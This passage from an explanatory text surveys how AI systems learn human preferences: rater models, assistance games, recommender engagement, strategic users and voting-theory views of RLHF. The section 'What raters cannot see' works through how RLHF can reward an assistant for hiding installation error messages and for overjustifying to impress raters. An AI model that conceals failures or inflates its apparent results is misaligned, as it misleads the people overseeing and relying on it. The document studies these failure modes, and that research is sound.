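The model of human choice can also be wrong when people compare video clips. Christiano and colleagues' reward model, like most later ones, assumes that raters prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that raters also consider how good the machine's decisions are. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't yet hit it, while another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would probably prefer the second.

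Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge a clip by how far it falls short of the best possible play. They call this shortfall the clip's regret. When each action has a certain outcome, it is

value at the start − (rewards during the clip + value at the end),

where both values assume the best possible play from that point on.

Suppose a robot is five steps from a goal and every step has a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will choose each clip half the time. The robot ends the first clip three steps from the goal, so the shortfall is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. It ends the second clip seven steps away, so the shortfall is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If raters judge by shortfall with softmax noise and σ = 1, they choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

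A developer who assumes that people judge the clips by total reward will infer that a step towards the goal is worth 2 more than a step away. Because the clips are equally long, rewards of 2 for a step towards the goal and 0 for a step away fit the judgements as well as rewards of 0 and −2. With rewards of 2 and 0 and no discounting, the robot would collect more reward by walking back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

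Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on shortfall always determine the best policies, while comparisons based on total reward sometimes don't. In comparisons they collected from people in a grid world, the shortfall model predicted choices better than the usual total-reward model, and the rewards inferred with it led to policies that matched people's interests more closely. The shortfall model assumes that raters can recognise good play, which is less likely when they know little about the task. It also assumes that raters ignore luck, so someone who buys a winning lottery ticket gets no credit for winning.

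### What raters cannot see

Raters may also miss part of what happened. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 5 to the user, a failed one −5 and an untouched computer 0. A rater who sees an empty log thinks it equally likely that the installation failed or that the assistant did nothing, and so values the result at −2.5. A rater who sees an error message knows the installation failed and values the result at −5. RLHF therefore rewards the assistant for hiding the message.

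The assistant may also take worse risks. If an installation has a 10 per cent chance of working, the true value of trying it is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 5 = −4, so the assistant should leave the computer alone. But doing nothing scores −2.5 in training, because it produces an empty log, just as hiding a failure does. Trying and hiding any failure scores 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 2.5 = −1.75, so training favours the attempt.

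Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because raters overestimate the result. They also describe overjustification, in which the machine gives up real value to make a better impression. Suppose the assistant could leave the computer alone and print a long log to prove it, with a penalty of 1 for the user's time. This would score −1, which is higher than either course of action with an empty log, although leaving the computer alone and printing nothing would be better for the user.

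Lang and colleagues prove that if any given situation always looks the same to raters, a suboptimal policy that RLHF ranks highest must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that raters make softmax choices based on their beliefs, so the problem doesn't come from careless judgement.

A developer who models what raters believe can sometimes work out the true value of each sequence of events, even if that model is slightly wrong. In other cases, the raters' comparisons fit several reward functions, and a machine that maximises the wrong one can do any amount of harm.

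## When people choose what they do not want

Even if an observer knew exactly which reward function explains a person's behaviour, that function might be the wrong goal to give a machine. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

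The guest chooses to eat another chip, while their stated wish might be for the host to move the bowl. Their considered judgement is what they would want after thinking it over with the relevant facts. Their welfare is how well their life goes, which can depend on things they never think about. If the bowl held salad, these four would probably not conflict.

What people say isn't always a better guide than what they do. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's stated reasons for wanting writing help with the choices they made. They ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had almost no correlation with their choices. They ranked the effort involved lower, though its correlation was 0.60. A designer who followed the rankings would give the most weight to urgency, even though it mattered least. Still, people can be wrong about why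 they choose something without being wrong about whether they want it.

### A user with two sides

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side. Suppose the user is watching short videos. After each one, there is a probability p that the impulsive side is hooked, in which case the user watches another without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay.

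The reflective side gets an average value of v from each video until it has had enough. After each video, there is a probability q that it still wants more. For every video watched, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. The reflective side knows that the impulsive side may take over, so it opens the app only if it expects the visit to be worthwhile overall.

On average, the user wants to watch 1/(1 − q) videos, each with a net value of v − W. The impulsive side then keeps them watching for another p/(1 − p) videos, which cost W each and give the reflective side nothing. So

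average number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

The table shows what happens when a company changes its app, with W equal to 1:

| Version of the app | p | q | v | Videos watched | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| More that the user wants to see | 0 | 8/9 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
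| Padded out | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 10 | 2 |

Two of the changes increase viewing from 5 videos to 9, but one nearly doubles the value of a visit and the other removes most of it. The padded version harms even a user with no impulsive side, like a long series of instructional videos when a short video would be enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the most valuable, it must either be harder to stop watching or hold the user's interest for longer with less value per item.

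If the company keeps raising p in the original app, viewing increases until p reaches 5/6. The user then watches 10 videos and gets no value from the visit. If p goes any higher, the reflective side stops opening the app, and viewing drops to zero. This can happen even if the company only wants its users to be happy, because it treats viewing time as a measure of value.

Making videos harder to resist can be good for viewers if it also makes the videos more enjoyable. If v = 2 + 0.8p, for example, the value of a visit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9. Viewing keeps rising over the whole range.

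The company can tell these cases apart with other data. It could ask users how many videos they meant to watch. Users of the improved app would say 9 and watch 9, but users of the app that is harder to stop watching would say 5. It could also count visits, because when an app becomes harder to leave, people with better things to do stop opening it, even as those who remain watch for longer. Finally, it could suggest a break, which gives the reflective side a chance to take over. This would end many visits if users were hooked, and few if they still wanted to watch. Reducing unwanted viewing is not a sufficient goal, though, because the company could achieve it with an app that nobody opens.

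Some evidence suggests that intentions are the right thing to ask about. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) found that the gap between intended and actual use was by far the strongest predictor of whether people regretted a social media session. An app can't observe that gap without asking users what they intended. A model that relied on context and wearable sensors scored 0.74 at distinguishing a person's regretted sessions from their other ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

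### Evidence from a social network

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users. For each user, they collected the ten tweets the algorithm ranked highest and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw these tweets in random order and, for each one, said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

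Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted from political content, though not from tweets in general.

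Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's feed. It was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed can therefore give people what they ask for and still leave them with a one-sided view of politics. When the researchers broke ties between ratings in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the feed becoming one-sided in this way.

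The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per user, half of which the algorithm had already selected. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study didn't follow them over time.

### Evidence from chat assistants

Developers can train chat assistants on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users let Claude make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled.

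The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But when the conversation showed that users had actually acted against their own values, they gave much lower ratings than average, often with signs of regret. Some had sent a message that the assistant wrote for them and later said "it wasn't me". Users who had actually adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

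These ratings can't show that the risk was why users liked the assistant's answers, because nobody rated a safer answer to the same request. Users also chose whether to leave a rating, and the automated classifier made mistakes. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts. This did not noticeably change the share of answers that encouraged users to give up their own judgement.

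*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, which gives firmer evidence about causes. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chat assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how strongly its replies encouraged a relationship with the user.

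In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Developers who relied on ratings from single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people like a friendly assistant in the long run. People with the friendlier versions were also sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average over the month, and saw no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health.

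Across all versions, 23 per cent of participants came to like the assistant less while becoming sadder about parting from it. Friendliness made this pattern slightly more common, adding about one case for every 23 people. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

### When the machine changes what people want

The friendlier versions also increased people's interest in seeking AI companionship in future by almost 6 points. If using an assistant changes what people want from it, a developer has to decide whether to serve their old wishes or their new ones.

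*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos but would become a keen believer if he did. Suppose that a day of these videos is worth −100 to Bob as he is now and 100 to him once he believes in them, and that a day without them is worth 0. A machine that adds up Bob's evaluation of each day will show him the videos if it plans for three days or more, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A machine that goes by his final opinion will show them even if it plans for only one day.

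Following Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if Bob already believed in the conspiracies, the machine would keep him believing them, and try to convert him back if he ever changed his mind. Following initial preferences can also lead to misery. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A machine that serves this ambition will push him into a life he then hates.

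Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for the machine:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The machine gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | The machine can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | It can lock in old wishes or make the person miserable |
| The person as they would have been without the machine | The machine cannot aim to improve on how their wishes would have developed anyway |
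| The person at each moment, if the machine leaves their wishes to develop naturally | The machine may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person at each moment, with no planning ahead | The machine is less capable and can still favour clickbait |
| One version of the person, such as a better-informed one | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version the person could become, none of which may end up worse off than without the machine | The machine may be able to do almost nothing |

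Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise long-term engagement are closest to the first row. RLHF resembles the second, because an answer may already have persuaded raters by the time they judge it.

More data about Bob would not show which row is right. Suppose the videos were piano lessons, which bore him now but he would come to love. The numbers could be the same, yet many people would want the machine to encourage him. Carroll and colleagues point out that people often help one another acceptably without a general theory of which changes are legitimate, and they hope that machines can too.

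### Preferences or the standards of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Carroll, Tan Zhi-Xuan and others, argues that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and they may have no fixed rate for trading one value against another. Someone choosing between a career abroad and caring for a parent may not have ranked the two, so a reward function that ranks them adds a ranking the person hasn't made. The paper accepts reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to weigh quality against cost.

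It also argues that RLHF already aims at something other than users' preferences, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than say what they would want for themselves. It proposes making such standards the explicit target and adapting them to each system's role. A good assistant would admit that it is unsure what a person wants, help them understand the options, and leave hard choices to them. It would put their values ahead of a passing request, let those values change without manipulating them, and refuse to help the person harm others. It would still have to learn each user's preferences to do this well.

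The standards can conflict, however. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant seems to have to choose between respecting her values by refusing and respecting her right to decide by ordering the food. Somebody also has to write the standards, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that everyone affected negotiate them, but people may not agree.

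Researchers who want to keep preferences as the target can reply that the evidence so far counts only against crude ways of measuring them. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. They suggest using surveys, which are too rare to replace data on behaviour, to find out where engagement is a good guide to value, and relying on engagement only there. Other researchers want the machine to serve the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Someone who buys useless vitamins to prevent colds would then get help preventing colds. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) extends the idea to what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection.

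*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts informed preferences as a partial solution. They work when people change their minds because they have learned something, but people also change their minds for other reasons. Derek already knows that poetry won't make him happy, so telling him again wouldn't settle whether to encourage him. Role-based standards don't entirely remove the need for idealised preferences, though. One of the paper's justifications for letting copyright holders veto the copying of their work is that everyone would prefer this policy if they properly understood its costs and benefits.

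Some of this disagreement is about facts. Researchers could tell people the results of Kirk and colleagues' trial and see whether they still choose the friendlier assistant. They could also test whether people who reflect on the same question reach a stable answer or one that depends on the order in which they hear the arguments. More stable answers would strengthen the case for targeting informed preferences.

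Other parts of the disagreement are about values. If Alice knows all the relevant facts and still wants fast food today, no experiment can show whether her assistant should keep the promise she asked it to make. Experiments also can't settle whether a developer may offer only a less friendly assistant to people who understand the risks and want a friendly one.

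## People who know that the machine is learning from them

People who know that a machine is learning from them may change their behaviour to influence what it learns. Someone who wants a robot to make their coffee tomorrow might make it more slowly today and show the robot where the spare filters are. Someone who wants to see fewer cat videos may scroll past one they would have enjoyed. Most of the methods described so far do not account for this.

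### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players see the situation and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a belief about what that function might be, and the person knows that belief.

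The robot's aim is therefore always to maximise the person's reward function, whatever that is. If it learns that the person wants coffee, it should fetch them some rather than start wanting coffee itself. Both players do better when the robot knows more, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The person first makes two items in any combination, then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples:

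| Person makes | Reward | Robot then makes | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Suppose a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. Their θ is 0.49, but the robot starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If the person makes two staples, a robot that assumes people simply make what they value most learns only that θ is below 0.5. The average θ is then 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each. The person gets 0.02 less value from their own items but 4.10 more from the robot's.

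Making one of each is worthwhile for the person whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. So an expert performance may not be the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects one.

Finding the best pair of policies is usually hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the problem reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, like Boutilier's interviews, in which the reward function is hidden. The robot then needs to track only the situation and its belief about the reward function. The reduction assumes that the two players can agree on their policies in advance, which people and robots can rarely do.

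The researchers tested the value of teaching by simulating a person steering a robot around a grid. The robot inferred the rewards using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, then acted alone from a random starting point. A simulated expert went straight to the richest spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A simulated teacher also visited other good spots.

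The researchers compared the two on 500 random reward functions, with either three or ten features. The robot lost less reward after teaching, and its inferred rewards and the behaviour they implied were closer to the truth. The differences were statistically significant on all three measures (F > 962, p < 0.0001). Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate number of mistakes. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that make the same path best.

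### How people teach

Real people also change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (first presented in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to cross a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Half of the participants simply did the task. The others knew that another person would watch them and apply the lessons to a different grid, and that they would receive a bonus for that person's points.

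The teachers visited a wider range of safe colours and often walked back and forth over them. On average they returned to a tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others. Extra steps carried no penalty, and both groups earned about the same on their own grids. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that did not account for teaching inferred the rewards more accurately from the teachers' behaviour than from the others'.

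### Mistaking a performer for a teacher

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows why it can be risky for a robot to always interpret people's actions as lessons, even if people sometimes teach. Suppose a robot watches someone walk through a park to learn whether the grass is open to walkers. If it is open, a performer, who is just trying to get across, is equally likely to take the grass or the path, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is open. If the grass is closed, both take the path.

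The robot starts with equal probabilities that the grass is open or closed, then sees someone take the path. A literal robot, which assumes that people are performers, lowers the probability that the grass is open from 1/2 to 1/3. A pragmatic robot, which assumes that they are teachers, concludes that the grass is certainly closed. The pragmatic robot infers too much if the person was a performer, and the literal robot infers too little if they were a teacher.

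To compare the costs, suppose that crossing open grass saves the robot 6 minutes, that asking for permission takes 1 minute, and that the robot never crosses unless it is certain that it may. After seeing someone take the path, the literal robot asks, because a one in three chance of saving 6 minutes is worth a minute. The pragmatic robot goes the long way round without asking. The average number of minutes saved is:

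| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Performer | 2.25 | 1.50 |

Milli and Dragan prove that these four pairings rank in the same order, apart from possible ties, in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. The pragmatic robot responds to teachers as well as possible, so it does at least as well with them as the literal robot does. Teaching a literal robot works at least as well as performing for it, since a teacher could otherwise just perform. The literal robot responds to performers as well as possible, so the pragmatic robot can't do better with them. So treating a performer as a teacher is at least as bad as treating a teacher as a performer.

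They then tried both robots on Ho and colleagues' data. The literal robot was slightly more accurate with the people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. In theory, the pragmatic robot should have done better with them. One reason it didn't is that the teaching model described only 70 per cent of these participants better than the performing model did. But in simulations this variation among people lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy only to 90 per cent, which isn't enough to explain the result. The participants must also have differed from the teaching model in ways that the researchers did not identify.

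### One round of mutual adaptation

A literal robot also has a serious weakness, because people may be unable to correct it. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot start with a stack of two blocks, and each adds one more. Design A needs both new blocks beside the stack. Design B needs one beside it and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot initially gives A a probability of only 0.2.

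If the person puts a block on top, the robot is sure that they want B. If they put it beside the stack, the literal robot reasons that a performer who wants A would always do this and one who wants B would do it half the time. The probability of A rises to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3,

so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. Whatever the person does, they get the wrong design. The same thing happens whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below 1/3.

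A pragmatic robot reasons one step further. It works out how a literal robot that sometimes slips would respond to each move, and then what a person who foresaw those responses would do. Someone who wants B should start on top, because the literal robot would then be certain of the design and less likely to slip. Someone who wants A should start beside the stack. Since each design has a different first move, the pragmatic robot can build the right one whatever its initial belief.

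Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible result if every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. The person loses nothing here because design B can be built in either order, but in the office-supplies example they lose 0.02 by making one of each. The theorem also assumes that people reason almost perfectly, and the researchers tested it by calculation, not with real people.

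The pragmatic robot can still build the wrong design for performers. If a performer wants B but happens to start beside the stack, the robot will build A. If 20 per cent of people want A, the pragmatic robot builds the wrong design for 40 per cent of performers, while the literal robot, which always builds B, is wrong for only 20 per cent. With teachers, the pragmatic robot is never wrong and the literal robot is still wrong for 20 per cent. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots nevertheless give people more control, because someone who knows the signals can get either design.

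### Learning how people behave around an assistant

Designers can also study how people behave around an assistant instead of assuming they are performers or teachers. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this with the building game Minecraft. The player can see the plan of a house but the assistant can't, and they share a reward of 1 for each correct move and −1 for each incorrect one. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

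The assistant uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next. During training, it uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves and choose between them, much as a chess program does. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn to predict and act at the same time, ended up building almost nothing. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it reward, so it learned to avoid guessing.

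Training the assistant also required a simulated player. Simulated players that planned almost perfectly predicted real people's actions poorly, and training with them produced the worst assistants. The best simulated player combined planning with imitation of five people in 18 recorded games, half of which included a human assistant. With the trained assistant, this player needed 179 building moves, down from 245 without it.

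Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for a program trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the player removed one block, it could remove the other extra blocks.

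Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this kind of training gives an assistant less reason to deceive people than RLHF does. Their assistant's reward depended on the actual house, so it could gain nothing by merely impressing the player. This was possible only because the researchers had the plan of every house. To train a chat assistant in the same way, they suggest using written descriptions of many tasks and having another language model judge whether each has been completed. That judge's mistakes could mislead the assistant.

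### Users who train their recommendations

A recommendation platform may want to sell advertising or keep people watching, even when [engagement is a poor measure of their welfare], so its users have reasons to influence what it learns about them. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models a platform that commits to a way of turning behaviour into recommendations, and a user who then decides how to behave. A naive user does whatever is best at the moment, while a strategic user also considers what the platform will show them later.

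In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave strategically. They recruited 750 people to use a music player and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player chose the songs at random, so nothing participants did affected what they heard.

The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of people in general. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The rest received no information about the algorithm.

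| What participants believed | Compared with | Change in number of likes and dislikes (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm focuses on likes and dislikes | No information | +2.9 (0.7) |
| The algorithm focuses on listening time | No information | −3.0 (0.7) |
| They will receive personal recommendations | A study of general tastes | +3.6 (0.7) |

Participants who thought the algorithm focused on likes and dislikes used the like and dislike buttons 11.7 times on average, while those who thought it focused on listening time used them 6.4 times. Participants who expected recommendations skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and clicked the player's other controls 6.9 more times.

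Some participants may have taken the information about the algorithm as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that this can't explain all the results, because people who were told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, although their instructions didn't mention those buttons. If people were only trying to improve their own recommendations, information about the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected to receive any. The researchers found no clear evidence that it did, which is harder to explain, though habits from other platforms may be part of the reason.

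The researchers also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to the algorithms they use elsewhere or hide things from them. About 47 per cent described doing so, 28 per cent did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and the standard deviation for the 47 per cent was 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to report it. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, or used private browsing so that a passing interest wouldn't affect their recommendations.

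### What a "like" measures

Suppose a listener thinks that liking a song will bring her n more songs by the same band. Each is worth d more to her than the song she would otherwise hear, and pressing the button takes an effort worth 1. Her gain from pressing it is

n × d − 1.

Her enjoyment of the current song doesn't appear in this formula, because she gets that whether or not she presses the button. For a song she loves but doesn't want to hear more of, d may be negative.

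If d is 0.4 and she expects five more songs, the gain is 1. Under softmax choice with σ = 1, she presses the button 73 per cent of the time. If she comes to believe that a like brings ten more songs instead of five, this rises to 95 per cent, even though her tastes haven't changed. The platform can't work out her tastes from the 73 per cent alone, because that figure also depends on what she expects the algorithm to do. She would press the button just as often if d were 1 and she expected only two more songs.

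This makes it risky to compare algorithms by counting likes. A new algorithm might get more likes because people dislike its recommendations and are trying harder to change them. Cen and colleagues' 2023 paper shows more generally that strategic behaviour under one algorithm can be a poor guide to behaviour under another. But if the algorithm stays the same and the platform's interests are close enough to the user's, strategic behaviour can help both the platform and the user. For example, the Blink-182 listener's thumbs-up was useful for choosing what to play next, even though it was misleading about the song.

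### What a platform can do

A platform could switch to signals that users are less likely to control, such as how long they pause on a post, but this works only until users find out. One participant in the music study already scrolled quickly past unwanted posts so that the algorithm wouldn't count a pause as interest.

Cen and colleagues instead recommend making strategic behaviour unnecessary. They call an algorithm trustworthy if users gain nothing by behaving strategically and receive at least some minimum benefit on average. To move towards this, they suggest offering users a choice of algorithms and ways to give feedback. For example, a music player could have separate buttons for "I enjoyed this" and "play more like this", so that a listener wouldn't have to use one button for both. She would still need to trust the platform not to treat the first as a request for more.

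Users can also try to change the platform's behaviour themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose reflective side commits to a way of engaging with content, and a platform that adapts to the engagement it observes. For instance, a user might consistently ignore clickbait even when it is tempting.

Some users try to improve other people's recommendations. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence what others saw. Many platforms predict one person's tastes from those of similar people, and with limited data they can miss the tastes of a small group. The paper shows that if enough mainstream users engage with something the group likes, the platform can learn to recommend it to that group without making anyone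 else's recommendations worse. If the mainstream users overdo it, the platform may start to treat them as members of the group.

The researchers also simulated this with data from the book site Goodreads, having 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked popular books add niche books to their records. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and the system's overall accuracy hardly changed. The false signals helped here because the people sending them wanted the niche readers to get better recommendations, but people whose aims conflict can use the same methods against one another.

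## Why people in a group gain by misreporting their preferences

In an assistance game with one person, the person has no reason to mislead the robot, because both want the same thing. When one machine serves several people who want different things, each may have a reason to mislead it. Suppose three colleagues share an office, and a thermostat sets the temperature to the average of their requests. They would like 18, 21 and 24 degrees, so honest requests give 21. The colleague who wants 24 can get it by asking for 33, because (18 + 21 + 33) ÷ 3 = 24. The others can exaggerate too, and the requests are then poor evidence of what anyone wants.

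### Mechanisms and dominant strategies

Game theory predicts how people will behave under given rules. Mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that would lead people to it, so it is often called "inverse game theory" (An and Du, 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*).

Each person has preferences that the designer cannot observe. A mechanism is a rule that turns everyone's reports into an outcome and, in some cases, payments. A dominant strategy is a way of reporting that is at least as good for a person as any other, whatever the others report. If honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone, the mechanism is strategyproof, and nobody needs to guess what the others will report. The thermostat is not strategyproof, because a colleague's best request depends on what the other two request.

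The revelation principle shows that a designer who wants to give people dominant strategies can't achieve more by replacing direct questions with something more elaborate, such as several rounds of bidding. Suppose everyone has a dominant strategy in some elaborate mechanism. The designer could instead ask people for their preferences and carry out each person's dominant strategy for them. Honest answers would lead to the same outcome as the elaborate mechanism, and a lie could only make the designer carry out a strategy that is no better for the liar. So if no strategyproof way of asking for preferences achieves a goal, no other mechanism with dominant strategies will either.

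### A Borda count

Five people must choose one of three options. Three people rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Under a Borda count, each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last.

| Reports | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| One A supporter reports A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A or B |
| Two A supporters report A, C, B | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
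| All three report A, C, B, and both B supporters report C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

Two A supporters can make A win by ranking C above B, although they like C least. If a coin toss settles ties, even one of them gains by doing this alone. In the last row, the B supporters realise that B cannot win and switch to C to stop A. C then wins, although all five people prefer B to C.

### RLHF as a Borda count

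A developer who trains one reward model on comparisons from many raters is holding a similar vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda count, here the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. Real training only roughly meets the theorem's assumptions, which are that data is unlimited, every pair of options is equally common, and the reward model can give any option any reward.

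The result follows from how developers fit the Bradley-Terry formula. The best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the option with the most wins gets the highest reward.

Suppose the five people are raters. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and 60 per cent of those with C, while B always beats C. On average, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 70 and C wins 20, which are the Borda scores multiplied by ten. The best-fitting rewards are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model predicts that 58 per cent of raters would choose B over A, but 60 per cent choose A. A language model trained to maximise this reward will produce B. If two A supporters choose C whenever they compare it with B, B's average drops to 50 per cent and the language model will produce A.

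Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from families with high incomes and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from poorer families. Suppose mentioning the grant has a value of 10 for the 20 per cent of students who need it and −1 for the rest. The average value is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average utility from comparisons alone. Students who need the grant therefore have a reason to misreport, for example by marking down the closest rival to the answer that mentions it.

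### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Other voting rules have the same weakness. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 separately proved that a voting rule cannot be strategyproof if all of these conditions hold:

- people may rank the options in any order;
- at least three options can win;
- the reports always determine a single winner, with no element of chance;
- there is no dictator, meaning a person whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

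With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win.

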